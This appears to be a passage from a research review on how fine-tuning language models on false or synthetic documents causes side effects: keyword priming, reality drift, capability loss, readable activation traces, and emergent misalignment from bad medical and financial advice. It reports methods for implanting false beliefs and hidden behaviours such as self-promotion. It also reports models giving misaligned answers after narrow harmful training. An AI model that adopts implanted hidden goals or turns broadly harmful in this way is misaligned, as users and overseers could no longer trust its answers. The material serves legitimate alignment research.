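A false claim can also affect a model's answers to logically unrelated questions. For *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models* (2024), Sun, Miller and colleagues wrote five paragraphs that contradict common knowledge, each with four to six unexpected keywords. In one, mammals appeared on Earth 79 million years ago. For comparison, they wrote mundane paragraphs that used the same keywords sensibly, and scrambled versions with the words in random order. They inserted these texts while fine-tuning an eight-billion-parameter model on ordinary instructions.

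After 200 differently worded versions of a false paragraph, the model could still predict many of the keywords 10,000 training steps later, without having seen the paragraph again. Even after only ten presentations, it could still predict some of them that much later. It forgot the mundane and scrambled versions much faster. After training on the false text, the model also began to use "79" for the running speed of mammals, the distance they travel and their DNA content. The researchers call this effect priming, and it was much weaker with the mundane and scrambled versions. The experiment used only five false paragraphs, which is too few to show which feature of a text causes priming.

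Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, followed this up with 1,320 short texts, from simple truths to random strings of words. The texts shared 12 keywords, with 110 texts for each. In one, the feeling of joy goes with the colour vermilion. After training on this text alone, a model sometimes gave vermilion as the colour of sand, polluted water or human skin. The researchers repeated the experiment separately for every text and calculated

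priming score = average of P(keyword after training) / P(keyword before training)

where the average is over prompts on the same theme, such as other questions about colours. The best predictor of the score was the probability the model had given the keyword in its original text before training. If that probability was above about one in a thousand, there was very little priming. Below it, priming was common. The pattern held in three families of models, and three presentations of a text were enough to produce it.

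Dividing by the earlier probability could have created this pattern by itself, because a rare word's probability can rise by a larger factor than a common word's. But the researchers also found the pattern among texts with the same keyword. The model's earlier probability of answering "vermilion" to a question about sand is the same whichever of the 110 texts it trains on next, so the division can't explain the differences between them. A mistake with a high score can still be rare. If a word's probability rises from 0.01% to 1%, its score is 100, but the model would still seldom use it.

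One possible explanation is that a model has to learn more to predict a surprising word. Raising the word's probability from 0.00001 to nearly 1 lowers the loss by about 11.5, compared with 2.3 for a word that starts at 0.1. In PaLM 2, texts that the model memorised more in the first few training steps also caused more priming. This wasn't true in Llama and Gemma, so the explanation is incomplete at best.

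The researchers also found two ways to reduce priming while still letting the models learn the text. The first was to rewrite the text with intermediate steps that lead up to the surprising word, making it easier to predict. On the 48 texts with the most priming, this lowered the score by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and 50% in the other two models. Since the rewritten texts kept the claim, this is good evidence that surprise contributes to priming. The second was to discard the largest 8% of the changes that training made to the parameters, which lowered the score in PaLM 2 by a median of 96%.

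Priming was much weaker when the question had a different theme from the training text. For example, training on a text about a colour rarely changed an answer about a country. Priming was also weaker when the researchers put the text in the prompt instead of training on it. Synthetic documents that explain a false claim at length may work somewhat like the intermediate steps, although these experiments didn't compare the two.

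### Telling real things from invented ones

Synthetic documents often mention companies, researchers and products that don't exist. A model trained on them should come to treat those inventions as real, but it may also become more willing to accept others. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, call this reality drift.

To measure it, they gave models questions with the start of an answer, such as "Is Tavoxidine real or fictional? It is". Tavoxidine is a made-up name. For each entity e, they compared the probabilities of the two possible endings:

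p(e) = P("real") / (P("real") + P("fictional"))

They averaged this over several wordings and system prompts. Reality separation is the average p(e) for real entities minus the average for fictional ones. The subtraction cancels out a general preference for the word "real". A model that always answers correctly and with certainty scores 1, and one that can't tell the two apart scores 0. Reality drift is the separation a model loses in training.

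Sutradhar and Roger, in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, used a version of this test to compare their own model, which takes its facts from a tag in the prompt, with models that were each fine-tuned on one false fact. They paired 24 famous fictional entities and 24 newly invented ones each with a real entity of the same kind, such as the invented mineral orrenite with olivine.

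| Model | Separation, famous fiction | Separation, new inventions | Average p(e), new inventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.992 | 0.938 | 0.008 |
| Fine-tuned on one false fact (average of 25 models) | 0.925 | 0.620 | 0.343 |
| Trained with facts in a tag | 0.985 | 0.842 | 0.116 |

The models fine-tuned on one fact still recognised Hogwarts as fictional, but they gave newly made-up things about a one in three chance of being real. They gave real things an average probability of 0.963, compared with 0.946 in the original model, so they became worse at telling real from made-up things entirely because they accepted more of the made-up ones.

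This change is partly reasonable. The model's training data describes Hogwarts as fiction but doesn't mention orrenite, so its answer about orrenite has to come from a general expectation about unfamiliar names. Thousands of documents that describe unfamiliar things in a matter-of-fact way are a reason to change that expectation. The test also doesn't allow "I don't know", which would be the best answer for many of the names. A probability of 0.343 is closer to uncertainty than to belief that orrenite is real.

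Nutter and colleagues found much stronger drift in models they had trained to show hidden behaviours, such as promoting themselves. The training documents were written as evaluation reports, news articles and company messages, and described an AI system with the behaviour. In Qwen3-14B, the separation between real and made-up entities fell from 87 points out of 100 to 31. The models gave even a familiar fictional character, Harry Potter, a 55% chance of being real, up from 1%.

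In the same Qwen models, the probes' estimates changed mainly for real entities, unlike the models' answers. The average probability the probes gave that an entity exists fell from 76% to 60% for real entities and rose only from 45% to 50% for made-up ones. In the probe experiment with eight billion parameters, true statements also lost the most. A loss of separation can therefore appear in both a model's answers and its activations, but the errors can differ.

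### Collateral damage and where in training it happens

Nutter and colleagues also tested five false claims of a more familiar kind, including that Ed Sheeran won the Olympic 100 metres in 2024. They suspected that the damage occurs because the documents interfere with the training that turned a pretrained model into an assistant. To test this, they fine-tuned the pretrained model instead and added the resulting change in its weights to the finished assistant:

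grafted model = finished model + (pretrained model after fine-tuning − pretrained model)

They call this grafting. The table compares it with fine-tuning the finished model directly. Because grafting implanted the claims less strongly, the table also includes direct fine-tuning stopped early, at about the same strength of belief as grafting produced. GPQA-Diamond tests graduate-level science. Decisiveness measures how consistently a model prefers one item to another. It is the average of |2P − 1| over many pairs, where P is the probability of preferring the first item, so choosing at random scores 0. All figures are out of 100.

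| Measure | Original | Direct | Direct, stopped early | Grafted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief rate | 9.8 | 92.8 | 84.2 | 81.8 |
| Separation, real and made-up | 87.3 | 67.4 | 60.3 | 80.5 |
| Decisiveness | 65.3 | 30.6 | 33.1 | 60.1 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 62.1 | 29.7 | 37.0 | 57.9 |

Direct fine-tuning on a claim about Ed Sheeran, or a similar one, halved the model's science score. It also made the model less decisive, by roughly the difference between preferring one item 83% of the time and 65% of the time. Grafting avoided most of this damage. Results from the early-stopped models show that this wasn't only because grafted models held the beliefs more weakly.

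Believing something false therefore doesn't have to cause this damage, and the amount of damage varies widely between experiments. Sutradhar and Roger found no measurable loss on GPQA or two other capability tests, even in the models that accepted many invented claims. In a much larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, direct training on a hidden behaviour reduced reality separation by only about seven points, although this was one training run on one behaviour.

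In the most realistic comparison, the documents come before the assistant training, as they would if false text entered a pretraining corpus. Nutter and colleagues tested this with one hidden behaviour, a concern for animal welfare. The resulting model fully accepted the entities in its documents, but its average probability for other made-up entities was only five points above that of a control model. Later training on 200,000 ordinary examples may have prevented or reversed a drift towards accepting those other entities. Either way, results from fine-tuning a finished model probably overstate how much the same documents would disturb a model trained on them earlier.

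A simpler remedy is the short tag that researchers put before each synthetic document. In the models with hidden behaviours, the tag lowered the average probability for made-up entities from 59% to 28%, but it also weakened the intended behaviours.

Fine-tuning also changes how a model judges the documents themselves. Slocum and colleagues asked models to rate how realistic a sample of synthetic documents seemed. The original Llama model rated most of them as highly artificial, yet it still came to believe their claims when trained on them. After training, the models rated documents on the subject they had been trained on as more realistic, in some cases more realistic than ordinary web text. This may be because they had come to believe the documents' claims, or simply because the style had become familiar.

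### Traces of the training text

Some effects don't appear in a model's ordinary answers at all. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared models before and after fine-tuning on text that had nothing to do with the training. They ran both versions on 10,000 samples of web text and, for each of the first five token positions j, averaged the difference between their activations in the middle layer:

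δ(j) = average of [h(fine-tuned, j) − h(original, j)]

This average contained a great deal of information about the subject of the fine-tuning, though it should contain little if fine-tuning affected only questions about that subject. When the researchers translated the differences into words, 20% to 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning data, depending on the model. For a model trained on the false cake instructions, the relevant tokens included "Culinary". The researchers also added a multiple of the difference to the model's activations as it wrote. When they then asked the cake model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it produced the title of a "Cake Baking Method".

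They tested 33 models, 20 of them trained on false facts. They gave GPT-5 the words and the altered responses, let it send each model up to five prompts, and asked it what the model had been trained on. GPT-5 identified at least the general subject for 91% of the models. Without the activation differences, it did so for only 39%, even with 50 prompts.

Overfitting probably causes the traces. Every document in the cake corpus is about baking, so a model can lower its loss by making words about baking more likely everywhere. To test this, the researchers took the part of the fine-tuned activations that lay along the difference and replaced it with the original model's values. Predictions of the fine-tuning documents got worse, as expected if the model was using this shortcut. Predictions of ordinary web text improved in Qwen and Llama, so the shortcut had been making those predictions worse.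 The result for Gemma was unclear.

Mixing in other text makes the shortcut less useful. Adding 4,000 web documents to 40,000 synthetic ones weakened the traces considerably, and with equal numbers of each, GPT-5 could no longer reliably identify the subject. The added text also weakened belief in the false claims in a Llama model with one billion parameters, but this trade-off was much smaller in the other two models. These results support Slocum and colleagues' decision to train on equal numbers of synthetic and web documents in their main experiments.

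Mixing in ordinary text doesn't remove every side effect. Half of the examples in Nutter and colleagues' false-fact training were ordinary documents and conversations, but directly trained models still lost 20 points of reality separation. The traces come from the subject that the documents share, so true documents about baking would probably leave them too. To attribute a side effect to falsehood, an experiment therefore needs a control model trained on equally narrow but true text.

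### Bad advice and general character

Models fine-tuned on narrowly harmful data, such as bad medical advice, can become broadly misaligned and give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Nutter and colleagues describe this effect, called emergent misalignment, as a 2025 finding by Betley and colleagues. Training on insecure code had a similar effect in Tan and colleagues' inoculation experiments.

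Nutter and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-14B, using two datasets that Turner and colleagues published in 2025, one of bad medical advice and one of risky financial advice. Both consist of conversations, and the loss covered only the assistant's replies. The researchers repeated the training with three random seeds and asked the trained models eight harmless questions on other subjects, 100 times each. GPT-4o rated each answer for alignment and coherence. An answer counted as misaligned only if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, a threshold that excludes most gibberish.

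The model trained on medical advice gave misaligned answers 15.0% of the time, and the one trained on financial advice did so 17.0% of the time. These rates are high for harmless questions, but more than four in five answers didn't meet the definition of misaligned. The models had acquired a tendency to give misaligned answers, but anyone who assumed they were simply "evil" would predict most of their answers wrongly.

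In grafting, the researchers trained the pretrained model on the same conversations and added the change in weights to the finished model. Misaligned answers almost disappeared (0.13% for medical advice and none for financial), and training for three times as long made no difference. But when the researchers multiplied the weight change by 3 for the medical data and by 2.5 for the financial data, the rates rose to 15.8% and 12.2%, and most answers were still coherent.

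Nutter and colleagues take this to show that the pretrained model already contains what it needs to generalise from bad advice to bad behaviour. The result shows that a model can learn this tendency before any assistant training. It is weaker evidence about how easily this happens, because the effect appeared only after the researchers enlarged the weight change from training to several times its original size.

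Training on synthetic documents doesn't always have this effect. In the animal welfare experiment, 0.5% of answers were misaligned after direct training on the documents, compared with 0.8% for the control model. The documents contained made-up content but no harmful advice. Training on them did change the model's character in the way the documents described, as did training on the documents for the other hidden behaviours. Qwen3-14B's average score for how strongly it showed the intended behaviour rose from 24.5 to 60.9 on a 100-point scale.

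### Inferring an author

One hypothesis is that training on bad medical advice affects answers on other subjects because it changes the model's estimate of what kind of author it is writing as. This extends the idea of truthful personas from pretraining. The model has already learned to predict text by careful doctors, careless doctors and people who enjoy causing harm. It can fit thousands of bad answers by changing what it predicts about each illness, or by treating one kind of author as more likely, which improves its predictions on all the answers at once.

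An invented calculation shows how quickly the second option can pay off. Suppose a model starts with a probability of 0.01 that the author is reckless and 0.99 that the author is careful, and that a reckless author is 50 times as likely to write a given piece of bad advice. After one example, the odds of a reckless author are

(0.01 / 0.99) × 50 = 0.51

which is a probability of about 34%. After a second, independent example the odds are about 25 to 1, or 96%. Gradient descent doesn't carry out this calculation, but it rewards any change in the parameters that has a similar result. Since reckless people tend to be reckless about more than medicine, the model's other answers would change as well.

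Several findings fit this hypothesis. Minder and colleagues cite the 2025 paper *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* as evidence that persona features inside a model can control the effect. Tan and colleagues' inoculation prompt about a malicious assistant may have worked because it already accounted for the bad author, so the model was less likely to learn one from training. Joshi and colleagues found that training a model on false answers to some questions made it less truthful about unrelated ones.

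The hypothesis also explains why false documents about cakes might not change a model's character. A textbook author who gives the wrong oven temperature is mistaken, and mistaken people aren't usually malicious. The format may also matter, because training on conversations teaches the model to write the assistant's own replies, whereas training on synthetic documents teaches it to imitate many different authors. Researchers could test this by presenting the same bad medical advice once as an assistant's replies and once as magazine articles.

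But a habit can spread without the model inferring a particular kind of author. Training had made the word "vermilion" more likely, so it turned up even in answers about sand, which no kind of person would call vermilion. The activation differences suggest a similar explanation for at least some misaligned answers. In a model trained on risky financial advice, these differences pointed to words such as "stocks" and "investments" even on unrelated text, and GPT-5 noted that the model recommended extreme risks outside finance too. A general tendency to recommend risks could produce many of the same answers as an inferred reckless author.

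Training on harmful advice is a poor way to test whether a model is inferring something about the author or just being pushed towards the training text, because both explanations predict more harmful answers. Outdated facts could work better. A researcher could take claims about clocks from an 1890 manual, rewrite them in modern prose and fine-tune a model on them, then ask it about transport or medicine. A general push towards the training text would produce answers about clocks. If the model instead recommended travelling by steam train, it would have inferred something about when the author lived. One control would use current facts about clocks, and another would use outdated claims from many centuries. No single author could have believed all of those outdated claims, so an effect that depends on inferring an author should be much weaker.
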